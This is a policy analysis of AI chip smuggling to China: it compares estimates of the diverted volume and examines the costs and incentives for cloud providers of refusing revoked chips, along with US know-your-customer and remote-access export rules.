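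If the ownership figures include smuggled chips at all, they are probably among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents that belong to "other" owners. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a fifth of that category. But nobody could measure smuggling from the size of the category, because errors in it can be larger than the whole smuggling estimate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group corrected an error that had inflated the category by around 1 million H100-equivalents.

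### Why the largest clouds should hold few diverted chips

A smuggler has no good reason to sell to a hyperscaler. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler who sold to Microsoft at the manufacturer's price would give up a third to a half of what a Chinese buyer might pay. Hyperscalers also pay 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for the same servers.

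Hyperscalers also get their chips from Nvidia or established server builders, and Nvidia tracks how much they buy. Some chips go missing at server builders, which weakens this protection, but a server that disappears from a builder's warehouse usually leaves the hyperscaler one server short rather than with a smuggled one. Epoch AI assumes that none of the sales Nvidia attributes to its largest customers ended up in China. This assumption fits the known cases, most of which involve server builders or smaller Asian clouds.

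A diverted chip could still enter a large cloud, most likely through leased capacity. Microsoft rents computing power from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, so it can end up selling time on chips whose invoices it may never have seen. A large cloud provider that bought a neocloud would also acquire its whole fleet, including any chips the previous managers had bought carelessly.

Second-hand hardware is a bigger risk for neoclouds than for hyperscalers, which mostly buy new. The supply may be growing. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that data-center operators that signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Those chips may be lawful, but a sudden sale of used servers would also make it easier to hide unlawful ones.

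Finally, a cloud company may house a customer's own machines. As with any colocation landlord, it would need the customer's cooperation to check them.

### Estimates of the smuggled total

In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (October 2023), the Center for a New American Security guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. Estimates for the following years are far higher.

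CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modeled two smuggling routes and ran the simulation many times with different values for the unknown quantities. In one route, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy chips in bulk and send part of the stock to China.

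CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips, so the listings are better evidence that the chips are sold openly than of how many there are.

Epoch AI's estimate covers 2024 and 2025 and combines two methods. The first estimates how many chips left lawful supply chains. Indictments and news reports allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted, equivalent to roughly 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light. It based that rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method estimates sales on the grey market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each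 handles.

The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combined, they give 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In physical chips, the central estimate is about 466,000 and the range is 211,000 to 1.1 million.

ChinaTalk's estimate for the same two years is 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is only limited support for the estimates, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's grey-market method borrows from CNAS's model. Epoch AI's other method is more independent, but about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips come from two cases: the indictment of employees of Supermicro, a server builder, and allegations against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling. The Supermicro indictment concerns servers worth $2.5 billion but explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. When that case became public, ChinaTalk's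 median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 12 November 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, excluding chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Some accounts date the figure to December because Nanos and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, repeated it on 4 December.

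The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts could run depends on what the power covers. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 draws about 1,470 watts, including its share of the server and network, and a B300 about 2,260 watts. That would be enough for about 1 million H100s or 660,000 B300s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the same 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, which allows only 1,000 watts for each. If the power covers only the chips, at 700 watts for an H100, the number could reach 2.1 million.

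SemiAnalysis checks the number of GPUs leaving factories against the data centers where they should be. Its full model is private, but Nanos and colleagues also give public evidence from trade statistics. China records where its imports were made, while Taiwan records where it ships its exports. China reports 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, so most of these servers must pass through other countries. Many are ordinary servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware.

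Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-GPU server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 GPUs. Some of these may be legal, because the United States has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since December 2025. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 H200s have arrived.

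| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (466,000 chips) | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | Up to November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts (very roughly 0.7 to 1 million chips) | None given |

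SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of 2026, so it does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's. Evidence since April also suggests that Epoch AI's list of known cases was incomplete. Grunewald relays a report that a single intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than the list's total, although some of those chips may already be counted in it.

All four estimates count only chips that went to China. Diverted chips also reach other countries, apparently in much smaller numbers. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) describes a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

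### Where the smuggled chips run

Nobody has published a breakdown of how many smuggled chips are for rent and how many run in private clusters. The known cases include both.

A refusal would not reach chips that buyers use in their own buildings, because those chips have no outside host. DeepSeek is reportedly training a model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Dealers had the servers installed in Southeast Asian data centers, where Nvidia or its partners tested them, then took them apart, moved them through customs under false pretenses and rebuilt them in China. In another case in Epoch AI's list, a broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, lists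 purchases by Chinese universities among the active routes.

Other smuggled chips seem to be for rent. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China. According to the filings, a drone distributor owns the servers, and a subsidiary of an online liquor seller supplied them. Moonshot disputes the filings. CNAS cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that the Chinese rental market was already busy. Some of the chips in that market were imported lawfully.

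A Chinese cloud provider that rents out smuggled chips has little reason to check whether they have been revoked. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China. A drone distributor that gets no chips directly from Nvidia also has no allocation to lose.

Much less is known about diverted chips in clouds outside China. Epoch AI counts only hardware that physically entered China, so a diverted server running in Dubai would not appear in its total. The public cases are also a poor guide, because investigators have mostly looked for chips on their way to China.

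Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that this gives them access to about 1 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice its estimate of smuggled computing power. Most of these chips are not diverted, so a revocation check would not affect them. This kind of rental was generally legal until November 2026.

The check can also miss chips that are diverted later. The servers that DeepSeek reportedly uses spent time in ordinary data centers before being smuggled, and they would have passed a check during that time.

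### A rough estimate of coverage

The number of diverted chips that a refusal would reach is

*R* = *D* × *s* × *p*,

where *D* is the number of diverted chips, *s* is the share of them that somebody offers for rent, and *p* is the share of those rented chips held by providers that check. Revoking certificates over smuggling is still hypothetical, so the formula describes what such a scheme might reach, not anything that happens now.

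The values of *D* below are Epoch AI's estimates of physical chips smuggled through 2025. The values of *s* and *p* are the author's assumptions, since nobody has measured either.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diverted chips (*D*)** | 211,000 | 466,000 | 1,086,000 |
| **Share offered for rent (*s*)** | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| **Share of those with a provider that checks (*p*)** | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
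| **Chips reached (*R*)** | About 200 | About 3,700 | About 65,000 |
| **Share of all diverted chips** | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

In the low case, most smuggled chips are in private clusters, and only a few rented ones have reached providers that check for revoked chips, through leases or second-hand sales. In the high case, most smuggled chips are for rent, a tenth of those are outside China, and every provider outside China checks. Getting every provider to check would require either a law that many countries adopted or a condition that Nvidia could impose even on providers it doesn't supply.

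Even these figures are too high, because they depend on Nvidia having identified and revoked every diverted chip. If it had identified only a quarter, the share of diversion that Epoch AI assumes is discovered, the middle case would fall to about 900 chips and the high case to about 16,000. Nvidia would probably identify fewer, because a missing shipment is hard to match to individual chips.

Some of the remaining chips would be hard to check. By Epoch AI's estimates, only about three in ten smuggled chips were Blackwells, the easiest of Nvidia's smuggled models to attest. Most of the others were H100s and H200s, and a small share were A100s.

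The calculation might instead underestimate how many chips a refusal would reach in 2026. If SemiAnalysis is right, *D* has grown since the end of 2025, and if *s* and *p* stayed the same, the number of chips reached would grow in proportion. The percentage in the last row would not change, because it depends only on *s* and *p*.

The assumption about *p* matters most, because *p* rises twentyfold between the low and high cases, while *D* rises about fivefold and *s* threefold. Persuading another hyperscaler to check would barely change *p*, because it would hold so few diverted chips, however many chips it owned in total. A small cloud with 5,000 smuggled GPUs would more than double the middle case if it could somehow be made to check.

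## What a provider gains and loses by refusing

A cloud company that owned 5,000 smuggled B300s would give up about $250 million a year in rent by refusing to host them. A large cloud that found 50 of them in a fleet of half a million would barely notice the loss. So the providers with the most smuggled chips have the strongest financial reason to keep them running. Revoking certificates over smuggling is still hypothetical, and the worked examples below are the author's own, with real prices where they exist.

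### What refusing costs

The most obvious cost of refusing is lost rent. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour on 24 November 2026, according to an index kept by the startup Liquid Compute and cited in The Next Web's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026). At that price, a chip in use 80% of the time earns about $50,000 a year. Switching it off saves about $2,000 in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the provider loses nearly all of the rent.

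The loss lasts until a replacement arrives. The same article cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks. Over that time, a provider with 1,000 idle chips would lose $25 million to $39 million in rent.

The provider has also paid for hardware that it can no longer use. At $400,000 for an eight-GPU server, 1,000 chips cost $50 million. The provider may have a claim against the seller, but it can't collect if the seller was a shell company that has disappeared. It could still sell the chips on the black market, where Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, puts the price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million. A dishonest provider might prefer such a sale to keeping the chips in storage.

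Tenants may have claims of their own. A contract usually promises a certain amount of computing power, and a provider that withdraws a tenth of a cluster has to find substitutes or pay compensation. It could avoid most of this by writing future contracts that let it withdraw revoked chips, but that wouldn't help with existing contracts, some of which run for years.

Debt can turn a modest loss into a serious one. Many neoclouds borrow against their chips, as CoreWeave did in 2023 when it raised $2.3 billion partly secured by H100s. Suppose a neocloud owns 10,000 chips worth $500 million and has borrowed $350 million against them, or 70% of their value, under an agreement that caps the loan at 75%. If the maker revokes 1,000 of the chips and the lender counts those as worthless, the collateral falls to $450 million and the loan rises to 78% of it. The neocloud must then quickly repay $12.5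 million or default on the whole loan. Raising that money could be expensive, since CoreWeave's bonds were yielding more than 15% in October 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Finally, the listing might be wrong. Somebody could mistype a serial number, or list a whole shipment when only part of it went missing. A mistake that took 30 days to correct would cost about $4,100 in lost rent for each idle B300, or about $4.1 million for a wrongly listed batch of 1,000.

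Errors in a revocation list matter most to providers with few diverted chips. Suppose a hyperscaler has 500,000 chips, of which 50 are diverted and correctly revoked. If the maker also wrongly lists one in every 5,000 lawful chips, about 100 of the hyperscaler's lawful chips will be on the list. Two-thirds of its refusals would then be errors, even though the list correctly omits 99.98% of its lawful chips. The provider would lose little rent, but the engineers who had to pull those servers would soon stop trusting the list.

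### What hosting costs

A provider that keeps a diverted chip running can break the law even if it had no part in the smuggling. A BIS regulation called General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, store, use or service an item they know was exported unlawfully. "Knowing" includes being aware that the export was very likely unlawful, and the authorities can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

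A provider that checked a chip and learned it had been revoked for diversion would struggle to claim ignorance. One that never checked is in a better position, at least for now, because hardly anybody checks chips for this purpose. If checking became routine, a provider that bought cheap servers from an unknown dealer without checking would look much more like it was avoiding the facts.

The civil penalty for each violation can reach $374,474, as adjusted for inflation in 2025, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also issue a denial order, which cuts a company off from goods subject to US export rules. For a cloud company that depends on Nvidia, this would probably be worse than the fine.

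Nvidia itself could cut off a provider's supply of chips without proving anything in court. Nvidia or the server builder could also refuse repairs and warranty claims, but that is a weaker threat. A provider with smuggled chips probably never expected a warranty, and anyone can download Nvidia's standard drivers. Reuters also reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that the export rules ban from China.

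The damage to a provider's reputation depends on who its tenants are. A bank or an American AI lab might leave if it learned that the provider was running smuggled hardware, but a tenant who came for the lowest price might not care.

### When refusing pays

A provider motivated only by money refuses when

*p* × *L* > *R*,

where *p* is the chance of being caught in a given year, *L* is the total loss if that happens, and *R* is the yearly rent at stake. For *N* chips at an hourly rent *r*, in use for a share *u* of the time, the rent is

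*R* = *N* × *r* × *u* × 8,760,

because a year has 8,760 hours. At $3 an hour and 80% use, 1,000 chips earn about $21 million a year. If the yearly chance of being caught is 5%, the loss must exceed $21 million divided by 0.05, or about $420 million, before refusing pays.

Three dollars is now a low rental price for Nvidia's newest chips. Liquid Compute put the B300's rental price at $4.55 a year ago and $7.19 in late November. Another measure, in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), put the B300 at $10.85 on 28 November. The size of the gap suggests that the two measures cover different kinds of rental, so the table includes both.

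| Hourly rent | Yearly rent from 1,000 chips | Loss needed if *p* is 5% | Loss needed if *p* is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$3.00** (round example) | $21 million | $420 million | $84 million |
| **$4.55** (B300, a year ago) | $32 million | $640 million | $130 million |
| **$7.19** (B300, Liquid Compute) | $50 million | $1.0 billion | $200 million |
| **$10.85** (B300, EconoTimes) | $76 million | $1.5 billion | $300 million |

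A fine alone would rarely be enough. If the provider paid $50 million for its 1,000 chips and BIS treated the purchase as one violation, the maximum fine would be $100 million, about a quarter of the loss needed at $3 an hour and a tenth of the loss needed at $7.19. If BIS treated each chip as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to about $374 million, still too little in either case. BIS's largest standalone penalty as of 2023 was that year's $300 million settlement with the disk-drive maker Seagate over sales to Huawei.

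Losing future supply can cost much more. Suppose that a provider keeps a share *m* of its rent as profit after paying for chips, power and interest, and that a chip earns rent for *T* years. If being caught costs it *F* future chips, it loses *F* × *r* × *u* × 8,760 × *m* × *T* in profit. Putting that into the first formula as *L* gives

*F* / *N* > 1 / (*p* × *m* × *T*).

The rent cancels out. With a 5% chance of being caught, a 20% profit and a four-year life, the threat of lost supply is enough by itself to deter a provider that expects to buy more than 25 lawful chips for every revoked chip it hosts. If the chance of being caught is 25%, the threshold falls to five lawful chips.

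A growing neocloud with a few hundred suspect GPUs would easily pass this test. To pass, the small cloud with 5,000 smuggled GPUs would have to expect to buy 125,000 more from lawful sellers, about a quarter of CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025, so it would almost certainly keep its chips running.

The 5% figure is a guess, and checking a chip's status could change it. Somebody has already traced a revoked chip, so the authorities only need to learn where it is running. A live status query can give Nvidia a rough location. A provider that runs the query, learns that the chip is revoked and hosts it anyway has therefore left evidence against itself with its own supplier. That gives an honest provider a good reason to act on the result, but it gives a dishonest one an equally good reason never to check.

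The model leaves out conscience and the fear of prison, which would lead many managers to refuse to host a smuggled chip no matter how much they were paid. It is most useful for predicting what other managers would do.

### Why some hosts would refuse more readily

Hyperscalers lose the least by refusing. A thousand chips are a tiny part of their fleets, and they have spare machines for their tenants. They also have large businesses outside AI that a scandal over hosting the chips could hurt. The threat of losing Nvidia's supply is less convincing for them, because Nvidia is unlikely to cut off Microsoft, which provides about a fifth of its data-center revenue, over a few racks. Hyperscalers would refuse mainly because of the law and their reputations.

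An indebted neocloud depends on Nvidia for growth, which gives it a reason to refuse, but it may need the rent from hosting the accelerators to make its next interest payment. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worries about the most heavily indebted neoclouds.

Debt also limits how much a neocloud's owners can lose. Suppose their stake is worth $300 million. Any penalty beyond that falls on the company's creditors, so *L* is at most $300 million for the owners, however large the fine. If 1,000 revoked B300s earn $50 million a year, refusing makes financial sense to the owners only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 17%. The closer the company comes to bankruptcy, the less a fine deters it. Criminal charges would still deter its managers, because bankruptcy doesn't cancel a prison sentence.

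A colocation landlord earns much less from each chip than the neocloud does. A thousand B300s, with their share of the servers and network, draw about 2.3 megawatts. At an assumed $180 per kilowatt per month, the landlord collects about $4.9 million a year from them, roughly a tenth of what the neocloud collects from its tenants. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the prospect of losing $98 million when caught would be enough to make the landlord refuse.

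But the landlord also has less to fear. It buys no chips, so Nvidia has no supply to withhold from it, and it can truthfully say it never had a login on the servers. If the landlord evicts a customer over some of its machines, it may lose the whole lease. If the listing turns out to be wrong, the customer will sue. A landlord would probably act on a letter from the authorities but not go looking for revoked chips itself.

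### Nvidia's position

A provider can refuse a revoked chip only after the maker has revoked it, and Nvidia has reasons to hesitate to do so. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, while some American politicians wanted chips that could be tracked or disabled. Reber argued that a built-in means of disabling a chip would give hackers a single weak point to attack and would damage trust in American technology.

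He also rejected the comparison with phones, which owners can find or erase remotely, arguing that the user controls those features.

Revocation avoids Reber's first objection because it adds nothing to the chip that a hacker could trigger, although Nvidia's status service would still be a target. The comparison with phones is harder to answer, because a GPU's owner has no control over whether Nvidia revokes its certificate. A buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta who planned to rent out the chips might reasonably ask how revocation differs from a kill switch.

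Nvidia's finances are also linked to those of its customers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls the company "something of a central bank". Of that total, Parekh attributes up to $164.5 billion to guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers, and more than $7 billion to direct investment in AI cloud providers. The commitments include promises to buy computing capacity and to pay landlords if their tenants default.

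If Nvidia revoked a large batch of chips at a neocloud whose lease it had guaranteed, and the neocloud then failed, Nvidia would have to pay the landlord. This gives Nvidia a reason to be more lenient toward the companies it backs, or to settle such cases quietly. To avoid this, a government agency or an independent body could decide which chips to list as revoked, and Nvidia would only record the decision.

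The same ties give Nvidia a great deal of influence. According to Faisal, its purchasing commitments to neoclouds, worth up to $32 billion, take effect only if the operator secures financing, installs the equipment and wins Nvidia's approval. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* reports that Nvidia was also in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for Nscale, a young cloud provider building a 460-megawatt data center that Anthropic plans to use. Nvidia could make chip checks a condition of such support, although there is no sign that it has.

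Neoclouds might worry about what else Nvidia would do with the power to revoke. OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment at a campus in Ohio in return for a $105 billion guarantee behind the site, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). A neocloud considering AMD's chips would want to be sure that buying them wouldn't put its Nvidia certificates at risk. Written grounds for revocation and an outside appeal would help reassure it, and would also support Nvidia's claim that it hasn't built a kill switch by other means.

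### What happened in November 2026

The best available evidence of chip suppliers' influence over cloud providers comes from November 2026. By 3 November, Nvidia was telling cloud companies that at least 51% of their business had to come from customers with no link to China. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), a Russian report based on the *Financial Times*, says that the limit applied to all of Nvidia's customers, not only those in Asia. Nvidia issued no official document, and its sales staff passed the limit on by word of mouth. Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) quotes one reaction among foreign cloud providers: "It will definitely hurt business."

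BIS then announced its rule on overseas data centers on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Within a week or so, companies that sell Nvidia's chips had gone further than Nvidia. They told neoclouds that they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies, according to two people cited in a CNBC report (relayed in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A seller has good reason to be stricter than its supplier. It can't easily measure whether a neocloud rents 45% or 55% of its chips to Chinese firms, but a complete ban is simple to put in a contract, and losing one customer would hurt it less than losing its own access to Nvidia's chips.

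Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), Dell and Supermicro told their buyers about the halt, and it was unclear whether it would be temporary. The halt applied to whole countries, so a law-abiding cloud provider in Singapore lost its deliveries too.

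Sellers soon offered thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, attributed the surge in supply directly to the rule, according to The Next Web's *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026). Asian data centers began offering their spare capacity to American and European tenants, and the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19.

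That 7% fall is small compared with the 70% rise over the previous year. In the week to 28 November, rents for the B200, H100 and H200 all rose while the B300's fell, according to EconoTimes. This fits the explanation that owners were seeking new tenants for B300s bought for Chinese tenants, although Nvidia's own limit, announced before the rule, may have caused some of the fall.

Investors reacted much more strongly. Faisal reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 19.9% and Nebius's fell 26.7% between 13 November and the end of the month. Faisal also reports that the investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the following year. The share prices are weak evidence of the rule's effect, because Jensen Huang briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive at about the same time.

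Speed matters most for a revocation scheme. Suppliers took days to change the terms on which neoclouds could get chips. They needed no new hardware, and some of the change was never put in writing. Scarcity made this possible, because Nvidia could sell any chip it withheld from one neocloud to another. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes how closely Huang watches which cloud customers get chips, but it also raises the possibility of a glut next year, in which a neocloud could ignore a threat that would ruin it today.

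None of these terms mentions the status of a chip. They concern who will use the computing power, so a neocloud that rented smuggled GPUs only to Dutch universities would have met all of them. It is also unclear how much the suppliers achieved by themselves, since the sellers' ban followed a federal rule that they had to obey anyway. There is no evidence of any effect on providers that buy outside official channels, and B300 servers were still on offer in Shenzhen's grey market after the rule took effect.

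A chip check would be useful in cases like the resale wave, when thousands of nearly new B300s were changing hands quickly. Most of those resales were probably lawful, and a certificate check could identify diverted chips only if someone had already listed them as revoked.

### Getting others to refuse as well

A provider that refuses a smuggled chip bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits from less smuggling. Its competitors can leave the refusing to it and keep their own chips running, which economists call a free-rider problem. The problem is worse here because a refused chip can move to a less careful cloud, so the first provider may lose the rent without taking the chip out of use.

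Refusing revoked accelerators is a minor problem for providers that have few or none, but a serious one for small clouds that buy from the grey market and compete on price. If one of these clouds discards a tenth of its chips, its rivals will take its customers.

Providers could agree to refuse revoked chips together. Browser makers and certificate issuers set common rules through the CA/Browser Forum, but cloud providers have no such agreement about revoked chips. One obstacle is that competitors that jointly refuse to deal with someone can face an antitrust suit, and the owner of a wrongly listed chip would have a strong reason to sue. Relying on a government list with a published appeals process would reduce that risk. Another obstacle is that providers with smuggled chips wouldn't join.

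The members could still use their own purchasing to press some outsiders to refuse revoked chips. When Microsoft leases capacity from a neocloud, it could demand a recent signed status answer for every chip, and so could a large tenant such as Anthropic. A neocloud that wanted their business would then lose more by hosting revoked chips than by refusing them, even if no regulator checked.

Supply contracts would reach more companies. Nvidia and its sellers could require every buyer to check its whole fleet, including chips bought elsewhere, and to refuse to host any that have been revoked. That is more than they asked for in November, but it is easier to verify, because a signed answer about a chip is harder to fake than a customer list. The terms would have to be in writing, because a neocloud can't appeal a demand that a salesperson makes by phone, and a sales office under pressure to meet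 its targets might make exceptions.

Lenders may have the strongest motive to check for revoked chips. If a borrower defaults, the lender has to sell the chips, and a lawful buyer won't want revoked ones. A lender could require a status check before it pays out a new loan and every month afterward. A script could check 10,000 chips in an afternoon, and that many chips are collateral worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Lenders may be less willing to check the chips behind existing loans, because finding revoked ones could force them to report a loss. Nvidia could require the same checks when it guarantees a neocloud's debt.

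Insurers could lower the cost of refusing by covering the rent lost when a chip is wrongly listed. If one chip in 1,000 were wrongly listed each year and stayed idle for 30 days, the expected loss would be about $4 per B300 per year, so a policy could be cheap even after the insurer added its own costs and profit. The insurer could pay only when the owner proved that the listing was wrong, and could cancel the cover of any provider that kept a revoked chip running. No insurer is known to sell such a policy, and none has much reason to until a maker starts revoking chips over smuggling.

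## Joining the chip check to know-your-customer duties

A revocation check concerns how a chip reached the data center, while a know-your-customer (KYC) check concerns who will use it. Since November 2026, US export rules have required data centers abroad to check their customers for links to China and other embargoed countries, but nothing yet requires them to check their chips. Revoking certificates over smuggling is still hypothetical, but if a chip maker began to do it, a provider could record each chip's status in the customer files it already has to keep.

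### From hackers to AI training

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, mainly to prevent money laundering. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty for computing applies the same idea to cloud providers. Besides identifying customers, a provider may have to track how much computing power they use, keep the evidence and report some of them to the government.

In the United States, the idea of know-your-customer duties for cloud companies began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could catch up. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities.

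Commerce took three years to publish a proposal. Its draft rule of January 2024 would have made each provider collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and identify the real owners of foreign companies. To carry out President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the draft would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for those reports. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule, so American cloud providers still have no general duty to verify who their foreign customers are. Sanctions and export rules do forbid them from dealing with particular people and companies.

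Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the wider case for such a duty in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Training a leading AI model takes so many chips that few companies can supply them, and those companies already measure each customer's use for billing. A government can therefore work through a few providers instead of watching every developer. They also argued that controls on rented computing power can be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit or cut off a customer's computing power at any time, while a government can't easily take back an exported chip. They proposed a threshold, adjusted as the technology changes, so that only the largest customers would face the full check.

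The argument depends on the provider being willing to act as a checkpoint. It also assumes that the provider's own hardware is acceptable, because know-your-customer checks don't cover where the chips came from.

### What section 744.24 covers

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and added section 744.24 to the export rules. Because it is an interim final rule, Commerce could skip the usual public consultation beforehand, as Johnson explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

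The rule narrows a longstanding BIS position. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the agency concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover renting out computing power. Section 744.24 still controls the chips, not the rental contract. A company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to customers from certain countries.

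As elsewhere in export law, "knows" here includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a chip seller can't safely ignore signs that a data center in Johor was built for a Chinese tenant. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, the rule also presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use when a foreign data center will not or cannot disclose its owners.

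The countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, the list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. A customer counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese wherever its staff work. A start-up that has moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore might not, even if most of its shareholders are Chinese. But BIS expects data centers to look into direct and indirect ownership or control, so a provider that finds such shareholders should ask where the company is really run.

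The license requirement begins above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the operation. Nvidia rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The table applies the same method to other chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

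| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold | Eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A100** | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| **H100 or H200** | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| **B200** | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |
| **B300** | 54,000 to 60,000 | 201 to 223 | 26 to 28 |

The B300's speed is given as a range because it varies slightly between servers. Nvidia's data sheets often give a headline speed twice as high as the one used here. That speed applies only to calculations where half the numbers are zeros, and the export rules don't count it.

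A customer using 220 B300s 80% of the time would pay about $11 million a year at the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour per chip. That is a substantial customer for a neocloud but a small one by AI training standards. If 757 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold above which Biden's order required AI developers to report a training run.

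TPP measures speed, not total work, so the length of the rental doesn't matter. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for five years without taking the data center over the threshold, but renting 760 for a weekend would exceed it.

A provider can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings if those buildings are linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Three sites with 300 H100s each total about 14.2 million TPP, and the provider needs a license for them unless they operate separately. The law firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

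How to count several Chinese customers at the same site is less clear. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while the law firm's summary refers to "companies". A cautious provider would add those customers' computing power together. Even then, a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected clouds and no cloud would pass the threshold.

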